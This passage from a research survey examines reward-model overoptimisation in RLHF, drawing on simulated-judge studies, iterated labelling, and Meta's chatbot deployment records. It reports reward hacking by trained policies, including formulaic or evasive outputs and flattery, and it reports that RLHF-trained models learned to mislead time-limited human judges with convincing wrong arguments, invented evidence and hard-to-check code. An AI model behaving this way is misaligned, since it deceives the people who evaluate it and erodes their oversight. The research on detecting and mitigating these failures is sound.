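The reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, but they disagreed once selection or training had pushed the answers away from the labelled data. Two models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. With a larger T5 model as the judge, the best-of-n summaries chosen by separately pretrained ensembles beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85% for single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores often fell during optimisation against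 a single model, but only rarely with separately pretrained ensembles.

Pretraining five models is far more expensive than training five copies of one, and for a large reward model it could cost more than the labels it saves. Even then, some failures remained because every member of the ensemble made the same mistake:

- In conversations about being helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the labelled answers had that format.
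- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the reward models extended this preference far beyond the lengths in the data. An ensemble's estimated uncertainty is low in such a case because its members agree. In a mathematical analysis by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, an ensemble's average score approaches that of an infinite ensemble as models are added. The effect of independent errors on the gold reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but any bias common to all the models remains, and the policy ends up optimised for it.

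### Pessimistic scoring

Another approach is to change how strongly the system acts on a high score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a weakness of best-of-n, whose only setting is the number of draws, n. More draws make it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, but also that an overrated one beats it. In the paper's analysis, the possible loss from mistakes grows with the reward model's typical error multiplied by the square root of n. If that error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss could be around 0.1 at 100 draws and 0.5 at 2,500, ignoring constants.

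Their alternative draws many answers and picks one at random from those scoring above a threshold, rather than always returning the highest-scoring one. Each answer's probability is proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, which is determined by a setting called β. Suppose four equally likely answers have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 7. With β at 2, the threshold is 0.67, and the system returns the top answer 79% of the time. With β at 5, the threshold falls to −2.5, and the system returns the top answer 48% of the time. If the score of 7 was a mistake, the higher β limits the harm by returning that answer less often.

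This rule exactly maximises the proxy reward with a penalty on χ² divergence, the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend for training. Huang and colleagues prove that it guarantees a minimum performance that does not fall as the number of draws grows, though performance can still decline towards that minimum.

They tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where the gold reward is whether the answer is correct. The table shows how the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, changed on school mathematics problems relative to the starting policy. Each figure is uncertain by about one percentage point.

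| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The rule is thus useful mainly as protection against a poor reward model. It turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model and made no clear difference with the two strongest. Switching to a better reward model helped far more than pessimism did. The researchers also reported results for the best value of β, which a developer could find only by checking some answers against the gold reward.

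*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds a training stage that makes the reward model itself cautious. With this reward model, a policy trained on Reddit summaries without a KL penalty moved far from the starting policy and still performed well. This supports the view that distance from the starting policy is harmful only where the reward model is wrong.

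Guarding against mistakes that all members of an ensemble share requires a method that penalises unfamiliar answers even when every score is high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes such a method for best-of-n. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features. A poor prediction suggests that the answer is unlike those the network learned from, so the system lowers that answer's score. In tests with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the method resisted overoptimisation better than the proxy's score alone. A version that did not use the reward model's features gave little benefit. The penalty also lowers the scores of excellent answers that are unusual, so it gives up some possible gains for safety.

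### When the judge is wrong

All the experiments that use a gold reward model treat its scores as correct, so they can measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would give the trick a high score.

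The paper's examples include a clear mistake by the gold model. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, best-of-n selected the right answer, a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 draws, it selected an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The experiment counted this as an improvement, although a person would have seen a correct answer replaced by a wrong one.

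The simulated judge's mistakes matter most when the proxy makes them too. Both are usually language models trained on similar text, and the proxy learns directly from the judge's labels. If both overrate confident or long answers, the policy can raise both scores by producing such answers. The measured proxy error is then too small, and the judge's score peaks too late or not at all.

Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this when they added a second judge. Their T5 judge was trained on the same human labels as the proxies, so they also prompted Google's PaLM 2, which had no training on those labels, to choose the better answer. The same policies showed more overoptimisation when PaLM 2 judged them, and their win rates fell as the KL divergence grew. A developer who tests a policy with a larger reward model trained on the same data should therefore expect the result to be too favourable.

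A large gold model may also be unreliable on heavily optimised answers, where the experiments are most interesting, because those answers may be unlike any in its training data as well as the proxy's. At high levels of optimisation, the gold-reward curve may then reflect the extrapolations of two models, neither trained on human judgements of similar answers. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, but a developer who can check every answer automatically does not need people to label them.

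## Experiments on renewing the reward model with fresh labels

If developers fit a reward model only once, it keeps the same mistakes for the whole training run, however much the policy exploits them. With iterated RLHF, people can correct these mistakes, but each correction has to wait for new labels. The value of getting labels quickly therefore depends on how much each renewal improves the gold reward.

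### How a reward model goes out of date

A reward model goes out of date as the policy moves away from the outputs that people labelled. Collecting more labels on the starting policy's outputs does not fully solve this. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) explain in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the labelled answers, even with unlimited data. An answer's score reflects how it compares with the other answers in the data, much as a chess rating reflects results against particular opponents.

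Retraining the reward model on fresh labels can make the policy cycle between answers. Suppose 65% of people prefer answer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. A group can have such preferences even if everyone in it ranks the three answers consistently. If the policy mostly writes B, nearly all the informative comparisons involve B, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A 0.62 above B and C 0.62 below it. It then predicts that 78% of people prefer A to C, although 65% prefer C. Training moves the policy to A, and fresh labels then give C the highest score. After the policy moves to C, the next round of labels gives B the highest score, and the policy returns to B. This could not happen if people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the labels covered every kind of answer.

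Developers can also adapt a reward model to the current policy without collecting new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that refits the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. A policy trained this way reached a higher final reward than one trained with standard RLHF, which stopped improving early.

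However, reweighting soon leaves too few relevant labels. If the policy has changed by about 1.8 nats, as much as best-of-16 would change it, 1,000 old comparisons are worth only about 15 fresh ones by the usual rule for weighted samples. Reweighting also cannot help with kinds of answer that nobody has labelled.

### Early labels against fresh ones

Developers can collect all their labels on the starting policy's outputs before training (offline collection) or keep labelling the current policy's outputs throughout training (online collection). Christiano and colleagues compared the two in 2017 with a simulated judge, using 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Agents did poorly when all the labels came from the start of training.

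In Pong, a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent. Some agents whose reward models were trained only on early labels learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained agent loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips probably contained many examples of losing a point and few of winning one.

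In their normal runs, Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training but at a falling rate. Each time the length of a run doubled, the number of labels per time step fell by about half. The judge therefore gave as many labels between one and two million steps as between 10 and 20 million. This schedule makes the reward model reasonably good from the start and still lets later labels correct it.

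Ziegler and colleagues made the same comparison on language tasks with human judges. When the task was to continue a story in a given style, collecting labels online made no clear difference. With 5,000 labels each, the offline policy won 50% of comparisons with the online policy for cheerful continuations and 48% for vividly descriptive ones. The researchers suggest that style tasks need so little data because language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

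For summaries, the researchers used 60,000 labels, and online collection did better than offline collection. On Reddit posts, the online policy won 71% of comparisons according to the paper's text, but 64% according to its results table. On news articles, it won 65%. The offline policy's summaries of Reddit posts were also often inaccurate.

The test used 1,024 posts, so sampling error is about three percentage points and the online policy won on either figure. Variation between training runs is a larger source of uncertainty, and the researchers warn that the online policy's advantage on an automatic measure of summary quality may be largely noise. The labellers also liked copied sentences, so their preference for the online summaries does not prove that those summaries were better by the researchers' own standards.

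### Why developers collect labels in batches

Despite these results, Ziegler and colleagues decided against fully online collection for three reasons:

- **Software.** Labelling, reward-model training and policy training ran together in one distributed system, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run.
- **Debugging.** The researchers could not easily change one part and test it alone. They often had to switch to offline training to find a fault, then switch back.
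- **Quality control.** Scale AI had to adapt its checks to work quickly. Even then, the team often discovered a drop in label quality only after training had finished.

They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains, then retraining the reward model between rounds on all the labels collected so far. This leaves more time to check each batch.

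Meta used this approach on a much larger scale for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. Its labellers made more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new round, it collected labels on the latest version's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model's answers change.

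For the largest model, reinforcement learning took 200 to 400 updates of about five and a half minutes each, or 18 to 37 hours. Meta could have completed four to nine such runs in the week between label deliveries. Even with a very large labelling budget, it could update the policy faster than people could supply fresh judgements of it.

As the model improved, labellers more often rated one answer only negligibly better than the other or said they were unsure. The prompts also seem to have become harder, which may explain some of these near-ties. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the labellers' choice on 81% of pairs where they rated one answer significantly better, but on only 55% of near-ties.

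Each label is less informative when two answers are nearly tied. If 80% of people prefer one answer, a majority vote among seven people identifies it more than 95% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, reaching 95% takes about 270 people. A reward model can learn from many similar pairs, so it does not need 270 labels per pair, but later batches may still improve it less for the same money.

Meta also checked its reward model against a more general one trained on public data and saw no sign that the two were diverging. Meta suggested that repeatedly renewing its reward model might be the reason, but this is hard to confirm without a matching run that skipped the renewals.

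Meta's third RLHF version was trained only on answers from the second, which made it worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported that this fixed the problem, but published no figures.

### A prediction for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), to predict how much repeated rounds should help. They assume that the coefficients α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d (the square roots of the KL divergences) add up. Two rounds that each cover a distance of 3 (9 nats) would therefore take the policy to a distance of 6 (36 nats). They base the second assumption on their observation that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

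Suppose the developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and contributes

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

Multiplying by k and using log(d/k) = log d − log k gives a total of

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Running k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward of a single round. The gain grows with β, so developers with poor reward models should benefit most from renewing them. Renewal doesn't change the part of the loss that α represents. Gao and colleagues associate this part with regressional errors, such as those from noisy labels, which every new reward model would also have.

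The table applies the formula with illustrative coefficients α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, which make a single round peak at 54.6 nats. Every row has the same total distance.

| Rounds | Gold reward | Added by the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.53 | 0.43 |

Under the formula, the second round adds more than twice as much as the fourth, but the total never stops growing. This cannot hold for very large numbers of rounds. If the gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy at 54.6 nats can gain at most about 10.4, but the formula exceeds this after about 430 rounds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, because their curve should break down over very short distances. They did not test the prediction.

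### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) was the first systematic study of overoptimisation across several rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million, both tiny by current standards. A reward model with seven billion parameters was used in place of a human judge.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the judge picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They compared different ways of carrying labels, reward models and policies over to the next round, and repeated almost every experiment with eight random seeds.

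| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | The latest 1,000, a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, or every label so far | Using every label worked best |
| Reward model to train against | The latest, an ensemble of all so far, or one with their averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Policy to start from | The original starting policy, the last trained policy, or a mixture of parameters | The original starting policy was most reliable |

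In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original policy kept a positive gold reward at similar distances, whichever labels the researchers used.

Using every label gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons, so some of its advantage came from more data. But the other two options used only 1,000 comparisons and still did much better than the first round, which suggests that fresh labels helped too. Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on 4,000 labels of the starting policy's answers. A developer with a fixed budget would need that comparison to know how much of the improvement came from renewing the labels instead of buying more.

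The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but the improvements became smaller after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every setup. This broadly fits the logarithmic formula of Gao and colleagues, although four rounds are too few to distinguish slow logarithmic growth from a plateau. The first reward model learned from only 1,000 labels, so it had much room for improvement. Developers who start with 100,000 labels may gain less from each renewal.

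The study tests the formula only indirectly, because most runs restarted each round from the original policy. Each new policy in those runs covered the whole distance again with a better reward model, so the distances did not add up across rounds as Gao and colleagues assumed.

The runs that continued from the last trained policy matched the assumption more closely, but they did worst. They overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had also made the policy's answers less varied, so later rounds had less variety to select from.

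These failures do not contradict the formula either, because it applies to one distance divided into shorter rounds, while Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 steps in every round. With the illustrative coefficients above, any round that goes beyond 403 nats lowers the gold reward, and each further round of that length makes the policy worse. A fairer test would stop each round before the gold reward peaks, collect new labels and continue from there.

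Mixing the parameters of earlier policies gave steadier progress than simply continuing, but it did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. Both this method and ensembles of the reward models from different rounds worked better with reward models of 160 million parameters. Until developers can reliably stop at the peak, going back to the original policy is safer. This repeats the computation each round, but it prevents damage to the policy from carrying over.

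### When fresh labels do not correct the mistake

Retraining can fail if the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. Suppose again that answers are best at 400 words, and that the reward model can only fit a straight line to reward against length. Labels on answers of 100 to 300 words produce a rising line, so the policy moves to 800 words. Retraining on fresh labels for answers of 600 to 800 words reverses the slope, so the next policy writes answers that are as short as possible, and the cycle repeats.

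Keeping both sets of labels would not help, because a straight line cannot peak in the middle. A reward model that can learn a curve could use both sets to find the peak at 400 words. If it had only the latest set, it could still badly misjudge answers it no longer has labels for. This may be one reason keeping every label worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) warn that retraining can even reinforce a reward model's mistakes. They call this alignment collapse. Standard iterated RLHF trains the policy to maximise its current scores and ignores how its outputs will affect the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues derive what a policy would maximise if it took both into account:

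effective reward = current score + effect on future scores

The second term estimates how labelling an output would change the retrained reward model's scores for the policy's outputs in general. If the reward model overrates an output, people will judge it less favourably, and the next reward model will tend to give similar outputs lower scores. A policy that anticipated this would have less reason to produce the output.

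Gauthier and colleagues approximate the second term and add it to training as a correction. They report that the correction prevented collapse in small simulations and produced better answers than standard iterated RLHF with Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model. In tests with small networks, collapse was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward.

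Their proof assumes that any set of labels has a single best reward model, which is not generally true of neural networks. The reward models in Wolf and colleagues' study also became more accurate over four rounds, even though they were very small. Alignment collapse is therefore a possible result of renewing the reward model, but probably not the usual one.

### How long the rounds take

Asghari and colleagues' best method updated the reward model and policy after every 64 labels and needed less than a tenth as many labels as offline training. The labels came from a simulated judge that answered immediately. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 would take about 312 rounds. With human labelers, the waiting would add up to 13 days if each batch took an hour, or 312 days if each took a day.

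The next table shows how larger batches would shorten the wait for the same 20,000 labels.

| Labels per round | Rounds | One-hour turnaround | One-day turnaround | One-week turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 312 | 13 days | 312 days | 6 years |
| 640 | 31 | 31 hours | 31 days | 31 weeks |
| 5,000 | 4 | 4 hours | 4 days | 4 weeks |

Larger batches would probably need more labels to get the same result, since more of the labels would be for responses from an outdated policy. In Asghari and colleagues' comparison, renewing the reward model after every 25,600 labels worked better than offline training but not as well as updating after every 64.

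Whether the smallest batches are worth the wait depends on the price of a label and the turnaround time. At $1 per label, using 180,000 fewer labels saves $180,000. If turnaround is one day, the developer waits about 311 days longer than for a single batch, so each extra day saves less than $600, and most large developers would rather buy the labels. If turnaround is one hour, the extra wait is 13 days and each day saves about $14,000, which is much more attractive. For expert judgements at $86 each, the saving would be about $50,000 a day even with one-day turnaround.

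Renewing the reward model frequently can also require a lot of computation. A developer who retrained it from scratch in each of the 312 rounds, using all the labels collected so far, would process about 3.1 million labels in total, counting repeats, although people had supplied only 20,000. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adjusting the existing reward model after each batch.

A few large rounds may be enough for some methods. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that when DPO uses a large enough batch of fresh labels in each round, every round reduces the policy's error by a constant factor. A better policy writes more of the answers that matter, so the next batch of labels is more informative. If only the starting policy's answers are labeled, the worst-case error shrinks with the square root of the number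 of labels, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many.

If each round halved the error, four rounds would reduce it to a sixteenth, which would take four weeks with weekly label deliveries. Kim and colleagues also describe a way of choosing which answers to compare that needs only two rounds in theory. However, their proofs use a simplified policy and assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The batches may also have to be very large if the starting policy rarely writes good answers. A developer who can afford such batches could tolerate slow turnaround, while one with a small budget would depend more on getting labels back quickly.

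## Evidence from real judges and deployed products

A few studies of overoptimisation had people judge the outputs, and some developers have published records of their products. These are the best check on the simulated results. They also cover cases where the people supplying the labels can be wrong, a problem that is hidden when the judge is simulated.

### How people judged over-trained summaries

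Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, using a different KL penalty for each. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. The policy diverged from its starting point by 3.8 nats with a penalty of 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07, and 19.0 nats with 0.05. The most heavily optimised policy reached 250 nats.

The labellers' preference for the policy's summaries rose at first and then fell, while the reward model predicted further improvement. OpenAI later put the turning point for tasks of this kind at a KL divergence of about 10 nats. By 250 nats, the policy's summaries had become formulaic. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight published examples contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and a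 run of three question marks, whatever the post was about. The summaries still conveyed the gist of the posts but were badly written.

Most of the over-trained summaries end with a plea for advice, usually misspelled, and tests of the project's reward models suggest why. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a good summary raised its score from a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model 66% of the time, even though the posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. A larger reward model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time. About two thirds of the full dataset concerned relationships, and many of those posts ended with a request for help, so the smaller model had probably learned to score such pleas highly.

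The rise and fall match the simulated curves of Gao and colleagues. The human data also match the simulations in another way. At the same reward-model score, reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting policy than best-of-n, although labellers found the two methods' summaries about equally good. The human data cover only one reward model and a handful of policies, which is too few to test the formulas from the simulations.

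The results show that the peak can move. The final policy of the same size moved 18 nats from its starting point, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. It was optimised against a newer reward model, trained on about 65,000 labels instead of 47,000. More than 8,000 of the new labels compared summaries from policies optimised against the old reward model, so people had already judged the kind of output that the old model overrated. The team had also cleaned the data and improved the training settings, so the new labels may not account for all of the improvement.

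Labelling became harder as the policy improved, as Meta later also found with Llama 2. Two labellers agreed on about 71% of comparisons between summaries from the larger starting policy, but only about 60% after reinforcement learning. The larger reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70% to 62%, perhaps partly because the summaries were closer in quality.

### Reward models that come to disagree

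Testing policies with people requires more human labels, which developers are already short of. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe a check used at Anthropic that needs no new labels. They split their human comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and used the other only to score the results.

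The reward model used in training and a second reward model gave the policy closely matching scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores on average. Larger reward models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were more robust than smaller ones.

This check measures proxy error but cannot show whether the policy was getting worse. Like an ensemble, it also misses any mistake that both reward models share, so Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive. The 150,000-sample mark is best read as the latest point at which the proxy could have started to go wrong in these runs.

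They also had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training, who found that it improved considerably, but by less than the reward model had predicted. Part of the gap arose because the policy wrote one reply to a conversation that other models had produced during training, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with it. Scoring those real conversations with the reward model removed a significant part of the gap. Simulated studies usually test policies on the same kind of prompt they trained on, so their results don't include this error.

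Anthropic met a clear case of overoptimisation earlier in the project. Many policies recommended therapy or professional help at any sign of displeasure. The researchers had collected harmlessness labels by asking crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful of two answers. These labels taught the reward model what to avoid, but included few examples of good answers to sensitive questions. Evasive answers scored well, and the policy soon scored near the top of the range that the labels covered. More labels of the same kind would not have supplied the missing examples. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

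Bai and colleagues also tested the effect of fresh labels with the total number held fixed, which the simulated study of repeated rounds did not do. One policy was trained with a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other policy's reward model was fitted to the same number of comparisons, divided equally between early models, best-of-n selection and policies that had already been through RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment used only one training run for each dataset, but it is good evidence that fresh labels help even when they don't increase the total.

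### When the labels reward the wrong thing

All these tests use human preference as the standard. The best-known case in which that standard was poor is the study by Ziegler and colleagues. Their summarization policy, trained on two million samples, copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. By a smaller margin, they preferred the first three sentences of the source, a baseline that needs no training, to the policy's summaries.

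Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 were free of unsupported statements, compared with only 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy, but the instructions did not mention copying, and a labeller can confirm very quickly that a sentence appears in the source. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labellers only 46%.

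Stiennon and colleagues tried to close this gap by spending more on each label. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. Before seeing a post, labellers had to write down what they understood from each summary alone. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another. The researchers' larger policy copied no more from the posts after reinforcement learning than before it. But this policy had first been trained to imitate human summaries, which had reduced copying in the earlier study, so better labels were probably only part of the reason.

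**Wrong answers that convince people.** *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks with answers that a computer can check. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were correct, and paid them more for accurate judgments. The readers had three minutes and the programmers had ten.

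| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval by judges | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

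After training, the models gave hardly any more correct outputs. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes them comparable. The judges spent as long on the trained models' outputs, and the programmers wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the arguments had become more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. The programs had become harder to read, so judges relied on running a few tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program was easier to read and passed 58% of the full set, but it failed the judge's first test.

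The programming result is only indirect evidence about learned reward models, because Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to fit one. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset, because people had relied on similar tests in a pilot study. This reward's correlation with the judges' decisions was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between judges (0.63). When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the training method.

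**Cheaper or faster labels would not correct judges' mistakes.** A reward model can be wrong because it predicts people's judgements badly, or because it accurately predicts judgements that are wrong. Collecting more labels and updating them more often reduces only the first kind of error. Suppose hurried judges approve 80% of correct answers, 70% of wrong answers with a polished argument, and 40% of wrong answers with a clumsy one. Increasing the number of labels on polished wrong answers from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the 70% estimate from about 4.6 percentage points to about 0.5. This makes the reward model more accurate, but a policy that cannot find the right answer can still raise its approval rate by 30 points by improving its argument.

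Paying for several votes on each answer can even lead to more wrong answers being approved. If all wrong answers are equally convincing and judges err independently, the figures in the first row of the table imply that a majority of three judges would approve 45% of the wrong answers before training, slightly fewer than a single judge. After training, it would approve 79%, because most judges now make the same mistake and outvote the minority who notice it.

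Giving judges more time should help, but it makes each label slower and more expensive. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace, and the judges had three. They earned up to $3 for that time, so a careful reading at the same rate would cost up to $15. More time may still not be enough, because the reward model in the second row had learned from people with no time limit, and the policy trained on it still became more misleading to time-limited judges. Saving money on labels helps with this error only if the developer spends it on better judgements, for instance by giving judges tools for checking the answers.

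### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full record of a reward model in a live product. It describes 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

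In each cycle, the team sampled recent conversations and had annotators compare how engaging possible replies were. It then refitted the reward model on all the comparisons so far and trained a new version of the chatbot, partly by imitating high-scoring replies and partly by reinforcement learning. Before replacing the old version, the team gave the new one to a random group of users, usually 10% of traffic, for a week and compared them with a group of the same size.

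The reward models went out of date quickly. The next table shows how often each one picked the reply that annotators preferred, both in the newest batch of labels it was trained on and in the following batch, collected about a month later. In static labelling, annotators judged the last reply in an existing conversation, while in interactive labelling they chatted with the character themselves.

| Newest batch in training | Static, that batch | Static, next batch | Interactive, that batch | Interactive, next batch |
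|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

On new interactive chats, a month-old reward model did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. Noisy labels explain some of this. In a separate test, three annotators judged every pair. Training barely improved a reward model's accuracy when Nie and colleagues checked it against one annotator's choice, but raised it from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed. Noise cannot explain the whole drop, though, because accuracy on the October interactive batch rose from 50.3% to 64.4% once a reward model had been trained on that batch. The new labels contained information that the model had not learned from the old ones. Training on them did not make the reward models forget earlier data, and the December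 model did at least as well on September's labels as the original.

The week-long tests were mostly successful. In the table below, the win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. Breadth is based on how regularly people used the product, and depth on how much they used it if they used it at all.

| Version | Win rate, users' chats | Win rate, internal chats | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
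|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as improvements on both measures. Their figures support this for depth, but V8's breadth fell slightly, within the margin of error. The reward model also did not produce every gain. V9 introduced pictures that users could request, and in a separate test these raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as V9's entire gain in breadth.

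Engagement is also a proxy. People may talk to a character for longer because they enjoy it, because it flatters them, or because it spreads a one-message answer over five messages. An engagement test counts all three as success, and a week-long test cannot detect users who tire of the product after a month. Meta checked separately for unsafe replies, needless refusals and failures to stay in character, but it used engagement to choose the direction of training.

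### The version that failed

V12 had the highest reward-model win rate on users' chats and was the only release that reduced depth. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into producing replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. They also watch for disagreement between win rates on users' chats and on internal chats.

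The 65% limit doesn't fit the release results well. According to the paper, later versions stayed within it, but V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of any release. V11 also exceeded the limit and did very well on depth. Disagreement between the two win rates is a more promising signal, since the gap was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But V12 was the only failure in eight releases, so many other differences would separate it from the rest just as well.

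V12 proves that a reward model's approval can rise in a live product while people use the product less. Like most product records, it doesn't establish how often this happens or which of the many changes since V11 caused it. Developers also choose what to publish, so a collection of such cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Two of Meta's smaller experiments support firmer conclusions because each changed only one thing. In the first, the team trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from older versions. The recent prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Stale training prompts therefore do harm, as stale labels do.

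The second experiment tested whether the policy was using more emoji because the reward model favored them. The team removed all emoji from the text before scoring it, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was imitating earlier messages in the conversations, though anyone who had seen only the finished product would probably have blamed the reward model.

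### User reactions as a reward signal

A deployed product also provides labels that cost almost nothing and arrive within minutes. Meta recorded whether users gave a reply a thumbs-up and whether they wrote back within ten minutes, and trained models to predict both. At first the predictions looked very good because they generally favoured the same versions as the reward model based on paid annotators' judgments.

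Predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up proved unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. People usually saved a thumbs-up for the final answer and seldom gave one to a clarifying question, even a useful one, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They often gave one at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so it also favoured flattery. Thumbs-up were much more frequent for some uses than for others, which let the predictor score well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply. Meta now uses these predictions only to help select examples for the policy to imitate. Nie and colleagues say this is partly because V12 failed.

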